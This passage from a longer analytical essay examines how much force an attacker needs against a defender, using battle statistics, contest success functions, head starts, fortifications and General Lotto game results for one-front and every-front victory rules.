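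Comparing one army with one opponent removes most of this problem. The Dupuy Institute lists 70 American attacks on German forces in Italy in 1943 and 1944. The Americans won 43% of the 56 attacks at force ratios below 2:1 and 12 of the 14 above it. The same fit gives b of about 1.7 and r of about 2.5, or b of about 1.5 without the limited attacks. The estimate of b is close to Dupuy's figure for a hasty defence in rolling country, though it still combines the effects of German position and German skill. With only 14 attacks above 2:1, r could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4.5. Even so, the contrast with the pooled data is expected, because pooling armies of unequal quality makes headcount a poor predictor of the winner and the fitted r too low.

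Differences in troop quality may also explain RAND's version of the rule. In a 2010 test reprinted by the Dupuy Institute, Lawrence examined 98 engagements fought at between 2.5:1 and 3.5:1. Under the rule, attackers and defenders should have lost about the same fraction of their troops. The two fractions were within a factor of two of each other in only 19 engagements, and the attacker's was less than half the defender's in 71. The rule worked best for Soviet-style attacks, fitting 8 of 14. Lawrence suspects that it came from Soviet experience against Germany, when German troops inflicted about three casualties for each one they suffered. Using that ratio for b would count German skill as an advantage of position.

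### The attacks that never happened

Battle records also leave out the attacks that commanders decided against. Suppose that b = 2 and r = 2, and that every attacker has as many soldiers as the defender. Because of differences in surprise or training, half of the attackers fight as if they had twice as many soldiers, and the other half as if they had half as many. The stronger attackers have a 50% chance of winning, and the weaker ones have a 6% chance. If all of them attacked, they would win 28% of the time. But if commanders know how effective their forces are and only the stronger ones attack, attackers win 50% of the battles that take place. A historian who knew only the headcounts and outcomes would then estimate b at 1 instead of 2.

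Armies do seem to be selective about the odds at which they fight. Of 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 that the Dupuy Institute examined, 88% were fought at force ratios between 0.4 and 2.5. Lawrence explains that commanders usually join battle only at reasonably favourable odds.

Defenders' choices also affect win rates, but in the opposite direction. A garrison that expects to lose may withdraw or surrender before anyone attacks, which removes some easy victories from the attackers' record. Raw win rates therefore understate b only if attackers' choices affect them more than defenders' choices do. That is likely, since the attacker usually picks the time and place, but the records can't prove it.

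Commanders also tend to bring more troops against strong positions. This may be why attackers won less often at four or five to one than at a little under three to one. Excluding the limited attacks raises the win rate at the higher ratios only from 65% to 73%, still below the 83% at the lower ratio. Because commanders choose their numbers this way, extra troops look less useful than they are, and the estimate of r is lower.

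Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that the forces in the data partly depend on the expected result. Jia and Skaperdas list it as one obstacle to estimating contest success functions, along with structural breaks, which are changes in the technology of war that alter the formula. The seventeenth-century wars in Hwang's study and the tank battles of 1973 may therefore have different values of r. A convincing estimate of b would need something close to an experiment, in which the strength of the defender's position varied for reasons the attacker could not foresee.

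### Weak states that win wars

Whole wars present the same difficulties. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) measures a state's material power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. A side is strong if its power is at least ten times its opponent's. Arreguín-Toft then halves the strong side's figure, which lowers the threshold to 5:1, because such states usually have commitments elsewhere. The weak side won nearly 30% of the wars from 1800 to 1998 that meet this threshold, and its share of victories rose over the four fifty-year periods.

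These figures imply a smaller b than they may seem to, because multiplying population by soldiers exaggerates the gap in force. A state with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers has ten times the material power by this measure. If r is 1 and the stronger side attacks and wins 70% of such wars, b is 1.4 using soldiers and 4.3 using material power. Most of the wars must lie beyond the threshold, so the true values would be higher, but the choice of measure alone changes b about threefold.

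The political scientist Andrew Mack attributed weak states' victories to differences in what each side had at stake. A weak state fights for survival and a strong one usually does not, so the strong state's public or elites eventually force it to give up. In the contest model, this is a high V_D/V_A, not a high b. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often act as if their survival were at stake, as Britain did in the South African War of 1899 to 1902. Mack's theory also can't explain why weak states won more often over time when the threshold for relative power stayed the same.

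Arreguín-Toft argues that strong states lose when they choose the wrong strategy against their opponent's. A strong state may attack the enemy's army directly or use barbarism, and a weak one may defend directly or fight as guerrillas. If this is right, no single multiplier describes a weak state's advantage, because the effect of its strategy depends on the attacker's.

### Whether anyone can measure it

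Some scholars doubt that the defender's advantage is a stable quantity that can be measured. Biddle quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who in 1984 called the offence-defence balance "too vague and encompassing to be useful" for theory or history. Levy complained that writers defined the balance in contradictory ways, or not at all, and classified the same periods differently. Biddle also reports Jonathan Shimshoni's argument that attack and defence can't be separated. An army may defend a country by attacking locally, so a weapon that helps a defender in one trench doesn't necessarily help the defending state.

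Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replied to such criticism in 1998 by defining the offense-defense balance more narrowly, as a required ratio measured in money. It is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. They also assumed that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, which keeps differences in skill out of the balance. The contest formula similarly includes skill in A and D, so that b covers only the effect of position. Levy's complaint about vagueness is then much weaker, provided that anyone who quotes a value of b also states the measure of force, the level of combat and what counts as winning.

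Shimshoni's point is harder to answer because position and skill are not so easy to separate in practice. Biddle finds throughout the literature the view that the strength of a defence depends on how an army uses its forces. A deep defence with counterattacks is strong, while a shallow, passive one gives the attacker great opportunities. Even Clausewitz, who considered defence the stronger form of war, thought a purely passive defence absurd. He believed much of the advantage came from waiting for the enemy to commit and tire itself, then striking back. Two armies in identical trenches can therefore have very different values of b.

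For a single battle against troops in position, a range of about 1.3 to 3 for b is as much as the evidence can bear. Dupuy's factors mostly fall between 1.5 and 2.4, and the Italian attacks give about 1.7. For a whole theatre, Davis's calculations give 1.2 to 2.1 even when b is 3 in each sector, and slightly less than 1 in mobile warfare. Decisiveness is less certain still, with 0.9 from the pooled engagements and 2.5 from Italy, and it matters more to an attacker who wants a 90% chance of winning:

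| Defender multiplier | Required ratio for 90%, r = 0.9 | Required ratio for 90%, r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1.7 | 20 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 34 | 7.2 |

The required ratio is 2.3 times as large at the highest b as at the lowest, and almost five times as large at the lower r as at the higher one. The largest ratio in the table is hard to reconcile with the battle records. With b = 3 and r = 0.9, attackers with about twelve times the defender's numbers would win only 78% of the time, but in the records, all 22 attackers who outnumbered the defender by more than eight to one won.

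## Head starts and fortifications built before the attack

A vault door takes the same drilling whether the building has one guard or ten, and a moat takes as much filling for a garrison of fifty as for one of five thousand. A head start, h, describes such defences better than a multiplier does. In the lottery contest, the attacker's chance becomes

P = A / (A + D + h)

and the force the attacker needs is

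A = (D + h) · P / (1 − P)

Dividing by D shows that the head start works like a multiplier of 1 + h/D, which shrinks as the garrison grows. In the difference form, h adds to the lead the attacker needs:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(D + h − A)))

A − D = h + ln(P / (1 − P)) / k

In the all-pay contest with fixed forces, the attacker wins if A is larger than D + h. For h = 10 and k = 1, the required ratios are:

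| Defender's force D | Equivalent multiplier | 90% chance, lottery | 90% chance, difference form | All-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 99 | 13.2 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 9.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A head start protects a position even when the defender commits nothing to it, whereas a multiplier does not. In the lottery contest with D = 0 and h = 10, an attacker needs 10 units for even odds and 90 for a 90% chance of winning.

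The extra force an attacker needs for each unit of wall depends on the contest form. In the difference form, it is one unit, whatever chance of success the attacker wants. In the lottery contest, it is nine units for a 90% chance and 99 for a 99% chance, because overcoming luck takes that multiple of the defender's total strength, including the wall.

A head start is hard to distinguish from a multiplier in battle records. The engagements in the Dupuy Institute's main test were all of about division size, and if every defending force is the same size, a multiplier of 1.7 fits exactly as well as a head start worth 70% of a division. The two would predict very different results for a platoon or an army.

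### When a wall replaces soldiers

If both sides choose how much to spend, a moderate head start may not make the defender any safer. The wall is already there, so the defender pays only for D. With unit costs c_A and c_D and stakes V_A and V_D, as before, the lottery contest gives:

V_A(D + h) / (A + D + h)² = c_A

V_D·A / (A + D + h)² = c_D

Dividing the first line by the second gives A / (D + h) = V_A·c_D / (V_D·c_A). The left-hand side is the attacker's odds, and the right-hand side doesn't contain h, so the fortification doesn't change those odds. The defender reduces D by one unit for each unit of h. A multiplier of 3 on D, by contrast, would have cut the attacker's odds to a third.

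Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak, in *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests*, credit this result to Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) and show that it depends on every unit of effort costing the same. If each additional unit costs more than the one before, the side without the head start spends more than its opponent but still wins less often. Suppose the prize is worth 2, the cost of effort is the square of the effort, and the defender has a head start of 1. The attacker then exerts 2.6 times as much effort as the defender but wins 28% of the time.

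The substitution also stops when the defender has nothing left to cut. If the wall is larger than the total defence the defender would have wanted, D is zero and the attacker faces the wall alone. Its best attack then gives it a chance of

P = 1 − √(h·c_A / V_A)

which falls to zero when h = V_A / c_A. This quantity, the prize divided by the attacker's unit cost, is the most force an attacker would ever pay for. It can be thought of as the attacker's reach. An attacker that produces force twice as efficiently has twice the reach.

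### The threshold for attacking

The all-pay contest has the same threshold, because an attack is not worth making if getting past the wall costs as much as the prize is worth. A burglar who values a painting at $100,000 will not try to steal it if opening the vault would cost him $120,000. A burglar who is 25% more efficient can open the vault for $96,000, and if nobody is guarding it, the chance of a theft rises from zero to one.

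The jump in the attacker's chance of winning is less abrupt when the defender can respond. *The Value of Information in Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* (Seel, 2013) restates a result by Kai Konrad for two sides with equal costs and stakes. If the attacker would have to spend half the prize's value to match the head start, it stays away half the time, and the defender adds nothing to its head start half the time. Otherwise, each side picks a total effort (including the defender's head start) at random between the head start and the full value of the prize. The attacker wins 75% of the time when it attacks and 37.5% of the time overall.

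The same reasoning covers unequal sides. Let R be the attacker's reach and T the most force the defender would add to its wall. When R is between h and h + T, the attacker's chance is (R² − h²) / (2RT), and above that it is 1 − T/(2R). The jump is sharpest when the defender has relied mostly on the wall. With h = 9 and T = 1, the attacker's chances are:

| Attacker's reach | Lottery contest | All-pay contest |
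|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 9.5 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

In the all-pay contest, an attacker that becomes 11% more capable goes from never attacking to winning 95% of the time. In the lottery contest, the same improvement gives it a 5% chance of winning, and it needs a hundred times the threshold reach for a 90% chance. The decisiveness of the contest therefore determines whether an attacker that has just crossed the threshold is a serious danger or a minor one. It also affects how much the defender can learn from experience. When decisiveness is low, weak and mostly unsuccessful attacks will warn the defender that an attacker has crossed the threshold. When it is high, the defender can't tell from a long record without attacks whether an attacker is far below the threshold or just short of it.

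### Why a head start cannot stand in for a multiplier

*Favoritism in Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2008) studies an all-pay contest in which each side's score is a fixed bonus plus its effort times a weight. Its opening example is a Canadian research council that bases 60% of an applicant's score on past achievements and 40% on the proposed research. New scholars can have the weights reversed if that helps them. An established scholar therefore has a head start, but each hour spent on the proposal raises her score by less than it would raise a newcomer's.

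A head start affects whether the other side takes part, while a weight affects how the contestants who do take part compare. In Kirkegaard's model, each side privately knows its own type, which can be either how much it values the prize or how able it is. Attackers below some critical type stay out. Among those that enter, the head start makes everyone spend more but doesn't change which attackers beat which defenders.

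Suppose each side's type is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A head start of one third and a defender multiplier of 2 then both reduce the attacker's overall chance of winning from 50% to 33%, but they protect against different attackers:

| Attacker's type | Neither advantage | Head start of 1/3 | Multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
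| 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Average over all types | 50% | 33% | 33% |

The head start shuts out every attacker below 0.58 but gives no protection against the rest, who spend more and win as often as before. If matching the head start would cost at least as much as the highest value any attacker could place on the prize, nobody enters. The multiplier shuts out nobody but makes every attacker less likely to win. A defender who mostly faces casual thieves would therefore prefer the head start, while one worried about a single very able opponent would prefer the multiplier. Evidence that a defence stops nearly all attackers may therefore be a poor guide to how it would fare against an unusually capable one.

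Franke and colleagues compare the two advantages for a contest organiser who wants to maximise the contestants' total effort. Head starts draw out more effort than multipliers in the all-pay contest but less in the lottery contest, where the best combination includes no head start because the favoured contestants just work less. With both tools in an all-pay contest, the organiser can give the strongest contestant's rival a head start equal to the prize's full value to the strongest contestant. With suitable rules for ties, the strongest contestant then has to spend that amount to win.

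This ranking compares advantages by total effort, not safety, so it doesn't tell a defender which one to choose. But in the all-pay contest, the organiser's best head start exactly equals the attacker's reach. A defender, who wants to discourage effort rather than maximise it, can build slightly higher, and the strongest contestant then gives up.

### A head start of unknown size

Attackers often don't know how strong a defence is until they test it. In Seel's model, only the defender knows the size of its head start, while the attacker knows how likely each size is. The prize is worth 1 to both sides, effort costs 1 per unit, and the side with the larger total of effort and head start wins.

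If large head starts are less likely than they would be under an even spread between 0 and 1, the attacker behaves as though there were no head start and wins half the time. If they are more likely, it never attacks. For example, when the head start is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.99, the attacker wins 50% of the time, but widening the range to 1.01 cuts that to 0%, even though the average head start rises only from 0.495 to 0.505. If both sides knew that the head start was exactly 0.5, the attacker would win 37.5% of the time.

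Seel shows that a defender gains nothing on average from hiding its head start if large head starts are unlikely throughout the range. When secrecy does help, the weakest defenders gain most, because the attacker can't distinguish them from strong ones. In the example where head starts range up to 1.01, a defender with no head start keeps the prize without any effort.

Real attackers would probably not switch so sharply. The model assumes that the attacker knows the odds exactly and that luck plays no part in the contest, and attackers with different beliefs would start attacking at different points. The model still suggests that an attacker that gets better at estimating defences gains most against defenders who were relying on a bluff, without needing more force.

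### Building enough to prevent an attack

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed head start. A defender who builds one must decide whether to build only enough to weaken attacks or enough to deter them.

*Sequential All-Pay Auctions with Head Starts* (Segev and Sela, 2011) models a defender who moves first and an attacker who sees the defender's effort before choosing its own. The head start is a multiplier, t, on the defender's effort. Each side's ability is private, and in the paper's example half of all attackers have an ability below a quarter of the maximum. Without the multiplier, the most able defender exerts effort equal to a quarter of the prize's value, which deters that weaker half. The other attackers match its effort and win, because the second mover wins ties. With t = 4, the most able defender exerts the same effort, but no attacker finds it worthwhile to compete.

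*Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim 1995) puts the same choice into a model of a whole economy. People divide their resources between production, offensive weapons for taking others' property, and fortifications for protecting their own. The main question is when the economy has a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody makes weapons and all property is secure.

Gonzalez, in *The use of coercion in society*, builds on this work and gives a formula that makes the condition easy to derive. If an owner spends x on protection and a raider spends z on predation, then in the simplest case the owner keeps a share

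p = βx / (βx + z)

where β is how effective protection is relative to predation. To the raider, βx is a head start in a lottery contest.

Consider one producer and one raider, each with one unit of time. The producer builds walls first, taking time x, and produces 1 − x with the rest. The raider sees the walls and then decides how much time to take from its own production. A raid that uses time z brings in (1 − x)z / (βx + z). The first moments of raiding pay best, at a rate of (1 − x) / (βx), while the same time spent working would earn 1. Raiding is not worthwhile if

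x ≥ 1 / (1 + β)

The producer must also prefer walls large enough to stop raids. With smaller walls, the raider chooses its best attack and the producer ends up with √(βx(1 − x)), which rises with x until the producer spends half its time on walls. Raids stop when x reaches 1 / (1 + β). If an hour of wall-building is at least as effective as an hour of raiding (β ≥ 1), this threshold is at most a half, so the producer does best by building walls up to that point.

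Building enough walls to prevent raids takes 10% of the producer's time at β = 9 and half at β = 1. When β is below 1, the producer stops trying to prevent raids but still spends half its time on walls. At β = 0.25, it also loses half of what it produces.

The order of moves matters too. In Gonzalez's own model, everyone chooses protection and predation at the same time, and some predation always remains. At β = 9, people spend 8.3% of their time on each and lose a tenth of their output to one another. If they had first spent 10% of their time building visible walls, they would have stopped all predation, because a wall can affect a raider's decision only if it is already built and the raider knows about it.

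A raider who becomes twice as skilled halves β. If the producer had built just enough for β = 9 and can't rebuild in time, the raider now takes 29% of the output. If the producer can rebuild, it needs to spend 18% of its time on walls instead of 10% to stop the raids again. Here the edge an attacker needs depends on how quickly the defender notices and responds. Grossman's paper on territorial disputes includes the depreciation and obsolescence of fortifications among the factors that determine whether states can settle peacefully.

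Defenders may also tolerate attacks because preventing them would take too many resources. Grossman and Kim's *Predation and Accumulation* (1995) models two dynasties over many generations, one of which may prey on the other. In the early generations, the predator is poor relative to its prey, and the prey tolerates the losses. These losses are low because the predator is weak, not because the defence is strong. As the predator's relative wealth grows, the prey's property becomes less secure, until one generation of the prey builds enough fortifications to end the predation. Its property is then secure, but that generation accumulates productive capital more slowly than the one before because the fortifications take so many resources.

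*Trade and Security, I* (Anderson and Marcouiller, 1997) presents a related model of trade in which people choose between production and predation. Trade survives only within a narrow range of the security parameters, in some equilibria alongside predation and in others with defences that deter it completely. Better security can leave producers in large poor countries worse off because it changes the prices at which they trade.

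### Fixed and mobile defences

An attacker with only one way in can't avoid a fortification there. But most defenders have several places to protect, and an attacker who can see the fortifications can choose which ones to avoid. The General Lotto game shows how much this matters. In this game, two sides randomly spread their budgets over several fronts, and the side with the larger force on each front takes that front's value.

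Vu and Loiseau (2021), in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, added both kinds of advantage to the game. On each front, one side may have forces already in place and the two sides' units may differ in effectiveness. They gave numerical methods for solving it. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, then found exact formulas for a defender who chooses where to put its fixed defences. The defender places F fixed units, the attacker sees them, and both sides then distribute their mobile forces without seeing each other's choices. The best placement is in proportion to the value of each front. If the defender has M mobile units and the attacker has A, the attacker takes a share of the total value equal to

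A / (M + F + √(M² + 2MF))

as long as the attacker is not too strong. If A is greater than F and M is below 2(A − F)² / (2A − F), the defender instead keeps M / (2(A − F)). A defender with no mobile units keeps 1 − A/F, or nothing if A is at least F. Three ways of dividing two units give very different results:

| Defender's two units | Value held against 1 attacking unit | Attacking units needed to take half | Attacking units needed to take 90% |
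|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mobile | 75% | 2 | 10 |
| 1 mobile, 1 fixed | 73% | 1.9 | 6 |
| 2 fixed | 50% | 1 | 1.8 |

Suppose a defender has two units of force to protect ten equally valuable fronts. If the units are fixed, the defender puts a wall of 0.2 on each front. The attacker commits just over 0.2 to each of five fronts and takes half the value, and the walls on the other five only make it attack elsewhere. If the units are mobile, each front gets a random amount between 0 and 0.4, averaging 0.2. The attacker still sends forces to about half the fronts, but it can't tell which are weakly held, so it wins only about half of the ones it attacks.

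The difference grows with the attacker's strength. If the defender converts one unit from mobile to fixed, it loses only two percentage points against a weak attacker, but the force an attacker needs to take 90% of the value falls from 10 units to 6. Converting the other unit too reduces it to 1.8. An attacker slightly stronger than all the walls together can beat every one of them, but a small mobile force always wins somewhere by chance.

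Paarporn and colleagues show that a defender with only fixed units needs at least twice as many as a defender with only mobile ones to hold the same value. The factor is exactly two when the mobile force is at least as large as the attacker's. It rises to 2.7 when the mobile force is half the attacker's size, and to 10.5 when it is a tenth.

Fixed defences can still be worth buying because they are often cheap. A firewall rule, for example, doesn't require a salary. Suppose a defender could afford two mobile units against an attacker with one, and fixed units cost half as much as mobile ones. The defender holds 75% of the value if it spends everything on either kind, and 81% if it follows the best plan, which puts two thirds of the money into fixed units. If fixed units cost a tenth as much as mobile ones, the defender should put about 95% of the money into them, and it then holds 95% of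 the value. The best plan always includes some mobile units, and it includes fixed ones only if they are cheaper. A defender weaker than the attacker needs a bigger discount. One with half the attacker's strength should buy fixed units only if they cost less than half as much as mobile ones.

These results apply when the attacker brings only mobile forces. Paarporn and colleagues also consider a single front where the attacker sees the defender's fortifications and can respond with fixed units of its own, such as siege works. If the attacker's budget could buy more fixed units than the defender's, the defender should build none.

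Mobile defences depend on the attacker not knowing where they are. Paarporn and colleagues compare antivirus software, whose capabilities an attacker can learn in advance, with intrusion detection that the defender moves around a network. Paarporn and Marden likewise attribute the weakness of fixed units to their public placement. Espionage should therefore reduce the advantage of mobile units, and Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2024) calculate by how much in *The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games*. In their model, one player learns only whether the opponent has put more or less than a threshold amount on a front. In their example, this information raises the chance of winning from 65% to 73% for a player with 10 units against 7.

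Their formulas imply that when an attacker with one unit faces a defender with two mobile units, this single yes-or-no fact can raise the attacker's chance from 25% to 33%. If the attacker could see the defender's exact allocation, its chance would be 50%, the same as against fixed walls. Without the information, the attacker would need 1.33 units of force for a 33% chance and 2 units for a 50% chance. Better reconnaissance can therefore help an attacker as much as doubling its force. Scouting doesn't weaken fixed walls, but where there are many, it shows the attacker which ones it can avoid.

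Avoiding the walls works only if the attacker gains from any front it captures. An attacker that needed all ten fronts would have to get over every wall, including the five it would otherwise have ignored.

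## When the attacker must win on every front

The rules of victory can change the force an attacker needs more than walls or terrain do. Under the one-front rule, the attacker succeeds by winning any one of several separate contests, just as a burglar needs only one unlocked window to enter a building. Under the every-front rule, the attacker has to win all of them. The plotters of a coup, for example, who have to seize the capital, the airfields and the broadcasting stations in one night, may fail because a single garrison holds out. Game theorists have mostly studied the one-front rule, with terrorism and computer networks in mind, but their theorems cover both, because swapping the attacker and the defender turns one rule into the other.

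### When one success is enough

In the 1980s, the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying but failed to kill her. Its statement afterward included the words "We only have to be lucky once." *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) quotes this line to illustrate the position of a government that voters judge by whether it stops every attack.

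Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modelled a defender who must hold every front, where each front is a lottery contest and both sides choose how much to spend. If there are n fronts and the defender has at least n − 1 times as much at stake as the attacker, both sides spread their forces evenly over all the fronts. With ten fronts and nine times as much at stake, the defender puts nine times the attacker's force on every front and has a 90% chance of winning each one. But it holds all ten only 35% of the time, and the defence costs as much as it can expect to gain. A defender with less than n − 1 times the attacker's stake sometimes surrenders without spending anything. If the stakes are equal, it defends the ten fronts only one time in nine and holds them all about 4% of the time.

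Clark and Konrad found that many fronts reduce the defender's expected gain to zero, even if it has an advantage on each. With a defender multiplier b added to their model, the gain reaches zero when n − 1 equals b times the ratio of the defender's stake to the attacker's, where n is the number of fronts. With equal stakes and b = 3, four fronts are enough.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, made each front an all-pay contest instead. The attacker then strikes at most one target, choosing the target and the strength of the attack at random. The defender protects either every target or none, and in the equilibrium they describe it puts the same random amount on each. Against that defence, a weaker attack on a second target is pointless, because it could succeed only when the stronger attack would have succeeded anyway. In a lottery contest, a second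 attack is worthwhile because it is another chance to get lucky. Arce and colleagues also find that the attacker strikes at most one target when it can choose between conventional weapons and suicide attacks, which do more damage for their cost but come only in whole units.

### Exchanging the roles

The General Lotto game gives the simplest formulas for both rules. Each side has to keep within its budget only on average, so it can send more on one occasion if it sends less on others. In the basic game, with no fixed defences, the attacker's expected share of the value is

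A / (2D) if A is less than D

1 − D / (2A) otherwise

It takes half the value with a force equal to the defender's and 90% with five times as much, however many fronts there are.

Paarporn and Marden give the matching theorem for the one-front rule. The defender's chance of holding all n fronts equals the share it would keep in the basic game against an attacker with n times the force. They state the theorem for a defender who has to hold everything, but the mathematics doesn't depend on which side has the name "defender". The every-front result is thus a derivation from their theorem, with the two sides exchanged. The attacker's chance of winning every front is

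P = A / (2nD) if A is less than nD

P = 1 − nD / (2A) otherwise

For a chance of at least one half, the required ratio is

A/D = n / (2(1 − P))

Under the one-front rule, it is 1 / (2n(1 − P)).

| Fronts | Every-front rule, 50% | Every-front rule, 90% | One-front rule, 50% | One-front rule, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 150 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

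With ten fronts, an attacker who has to win all of them needs a hundred times as much force as one who has to win only one.

Kovenock and Roberson's theorem gives the same formula when each side buys its forces, except that each side's stake divided by its unit cost replaces its force. The theorem covers the every-front rule directly because it includes networks that fall only if the attacker takes every target. With equal stakes and ten targets, the attacker has even odds if each unit of its force costs a tenth as much as the defender's, and a 90% chance of winning if each unit costs a fiftieth as much.

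With the roles reversed, the attacker spreads its force and the defender concentrates. If the defender has one unit and the attacker has ten, the attacker picks a random number between 0 and 2 and sends that much to each of the ten fronts. The defender picks one front at random, sends it a random amount from the same range, and leaves the other nine empty. Each side is equally likely to have the larger force on the defended front, so each wins half the time.

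An attacker with 50 units sends between 0 and 10 to every front. A defender with one unit would almost always lose if it used that unit every time, so it saves up. Four times out of five it defends nothing, and one time in five it puts between 0 and 10 units on one front. It wins half the times it defends, so its overall chance of winning is 10%. An attacker with fewer than ten units also has to save up, and sometimes doesn't attack at all.

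### Fixed forces and secret deployments

If each side's force has a fixed size, the defender can't make these occasional stands, because a garrison of a hundred soldiers can't grow to a thousand on the nights it chooses to fight. The ratio the attacker needs for a 90% chance of winning is then much lower.

In an all-pay contest, an attacker with slightly more than ten times the defender's force is certain to win, because it can put more than the defender's entire force on each of ten fronts. With nine times the defender's force, it can match that force on at most nine fronts, so a defender that gathers its whole force on one front at random survives at least one time in ten. A 90% chance of winning therefore takes between nine and ten times the defender's force, instead of 50 times. By the same reasoning, even odds take between five and ten times.

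Paarporn and Marden report that the General Lotto game closely approximates the fixed-budget game when there are ten or more fronts. This holds when each side wants as much total value as possible, but not when the attacker has to win every front. The figure of 50 applies if the defender can draw on reserves or decide each time how much force to buy. If the defender's force is fixed, the figure is about ten.

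In both cases the defender relies on secrecy. If the attacker could see where the garrison had gathered, it would send almost everything there and a token force to the other fronts. With fixed forces and all-pay contests, the attacker would then need only slightly more total force than the defender, so ten fronts would be no harder to take than one. Visible walls have the same weakness, because the attacker can send exactly enough force to each.

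Whether defenders can keep their deployments secret depends on what they are defending. Arce and colleagues argue that in most applications defenders can either hide their resources or move them at random too quickly for an attacker to respond, citing computer networks, transport networks and borders. Their argument is much less convincing for defences that take years to build, such as a hardened power station.

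### Luck on every front

The every-front rule is harder on the attacker when luck matters, because the attacker has to be lucky everywhere. If each front is a lottery contest and both sides spread their forces evenly, the attacker wins each front with probability A / (A + D). If luck on one front is independent of luck on the others, it wins all n with probability

P = (A / (A + D))^n

Taking the n-th root of both sides and solving for the ratio gives

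A/D = P^(1/n) / (1 − P^(1/n))

In a lottery contest over ten fronts, an attacker who must win them all needs about 14 times the defender's force on each front for even odds and 94 times for a 90% chance. The second ratio is so high because the attacker needs almost a 99% chance of winning each front. For many fronts, the required ratio is roughly 1.4 times the number of fronts for even odds and 9.5 times for a 90% chance.

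Neither side can do better by spreading its force unevenly. The defender has no reason to concentrate, because the first soldier on an empty front reduces the attacker's chance there more than another soldier would on a front that already has a garrison. The defender also gains nothing by hiding its positions, since an attacker who knows where every defender stands still needs 14 or 94 times the defender's force.

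When contests are more decisive, the defender can gain by concentrating its force. At r = 2, if the attacker has at least n times the defender's force, the defender does best to put everything on one front and keep that front secret. The attacker then needs n times the ratio it would need on a single front. With ten fronts, that is 10 times the defender's force for even odds and 30 times for a 90% chance. If the defender can't keep its deployment secret, it can spread its force evenly, and the attacker then needs 3.7 times the defender's force for even odds and 9.7 times for a 90% chance.

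| Contest on each front | One front, 50% | One front, 90% | Ten fronts, 50% | Ten fronts, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, r = 1 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 94 |
| r = 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| All-pay, fixed forces | 1 | 1 | 5 to 10 | 9 to 10 |
| All-pay, General Lotto | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

As long as the defender can hide its deployment where that matters, having to win all ten fronts multiplies the ratio the attacker needs by about ten for a 90% chance of winning. For even odds, the factor is between 5 and 14. The range in the last column mostly reflects how much luck affects the outcome on a single front.

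If the defender has a multiplier b on every front, all of these figures are multiplied by b. With b = 3, the General Lotto figures become 30 and 150, and the lottery figures become 42 and 283. With b = 1.7, the estimate from the American attacks in Italy, the lottery figures are 24 and 160. If the multipliers differ between fronts, their sum replaces n in the General Lotto formula. One fortress with b = 10 and nine open positions with b = 1 count as 19 fronts, so the attacker needs 19 times the defender's force for even odds.

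### How many fronts are really separate

These large ratios depend on the fronts being separate. If ten military bases take orders from one headquarters, and capturing it makes five of them surrender, an attacker has to win only the headquarters and the other five bases. That reduces the number of fronts from ten to six, and the General Lotto ratios fall from 10 and 50 to 6 and 30.

Shared weaknesses help the attacker even more when it can exploit them from several places. Kovenock and Roberson's theorem covers such cases if one exchanges the players. A front that the attacker has to win separately counts as one. A group of g fronts counts as only 1/g if a success on any of them opens the whole group, because the defender has to guard every entrance and the attacker needs only one. The total replaces n in the required ratio:

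| Ten fronts | Counts as | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Five separate, five that open together | 5.2 | 5.2 | 26 |
| Two groups of five | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| One group of ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the attacker still has to take all ten fronts, but it needs less than half the defender's force for even odds. A defender who assumes that, with ten fronts to take, an attacker needs ten times its resources could overestimate the requirement by a factor of 25.

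Fronts can also share the same luck. Bad weather affects every landing beach on the same morning, and an attacker who has misjudged the quality of the defending troops has probably misjudged it everywhere. Suppose that in the lottery version a single draw decides all ten fronts half the time, and otherwise each front has its own draw. The required ratios then fall from 14 and 94 to about 5 and 50. If a single draw always decided all ten fronts, the ratios would be 1 and 9, as for a single front.

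The attacker may also be able to afford a few defeats. Under a majority rule, a side has to win more than half the fronts, and Paarporn and Marden note that researchers have found exact equilibrium strategies for this rule only with three contests. In the lottery version, however, it is easy to calculate what a small allowance is worth if both sides keep spreading their forces evenly:

| Fronts the attacker must win | 50% | 90% |
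|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 14 | 94 |
| 9 of 10 | 5.2 | 17 |
| 8 of 10 | 2.9 | 7.6 |

If the attacker can lose one front out of ten and still win, the ratio it needs for a 90% chance of winning falls by more than four fifths. Anyone who applies the every-front rule to a real conflict therefore has to show that a single surviving front would defeat the attack. A country left with one of its ten ports, for example, is in a very different position from a country with all ten.

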